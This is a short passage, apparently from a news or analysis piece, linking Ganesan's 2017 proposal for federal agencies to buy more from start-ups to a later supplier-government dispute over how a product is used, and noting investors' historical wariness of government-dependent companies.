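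Ganesan has made no traceable public statement on the dispute, but it bears on his 2017 call for federal agencies to buy more from start-ups. As Axios noted, venture investors had traditionally avoided most companies that depended heavily on government, because politics and procurement were too unpredictable. His proposals would have made it easier for young companies to win government contracts, but they offered no protection to a supplier that disagreed with the government over how to use its product.
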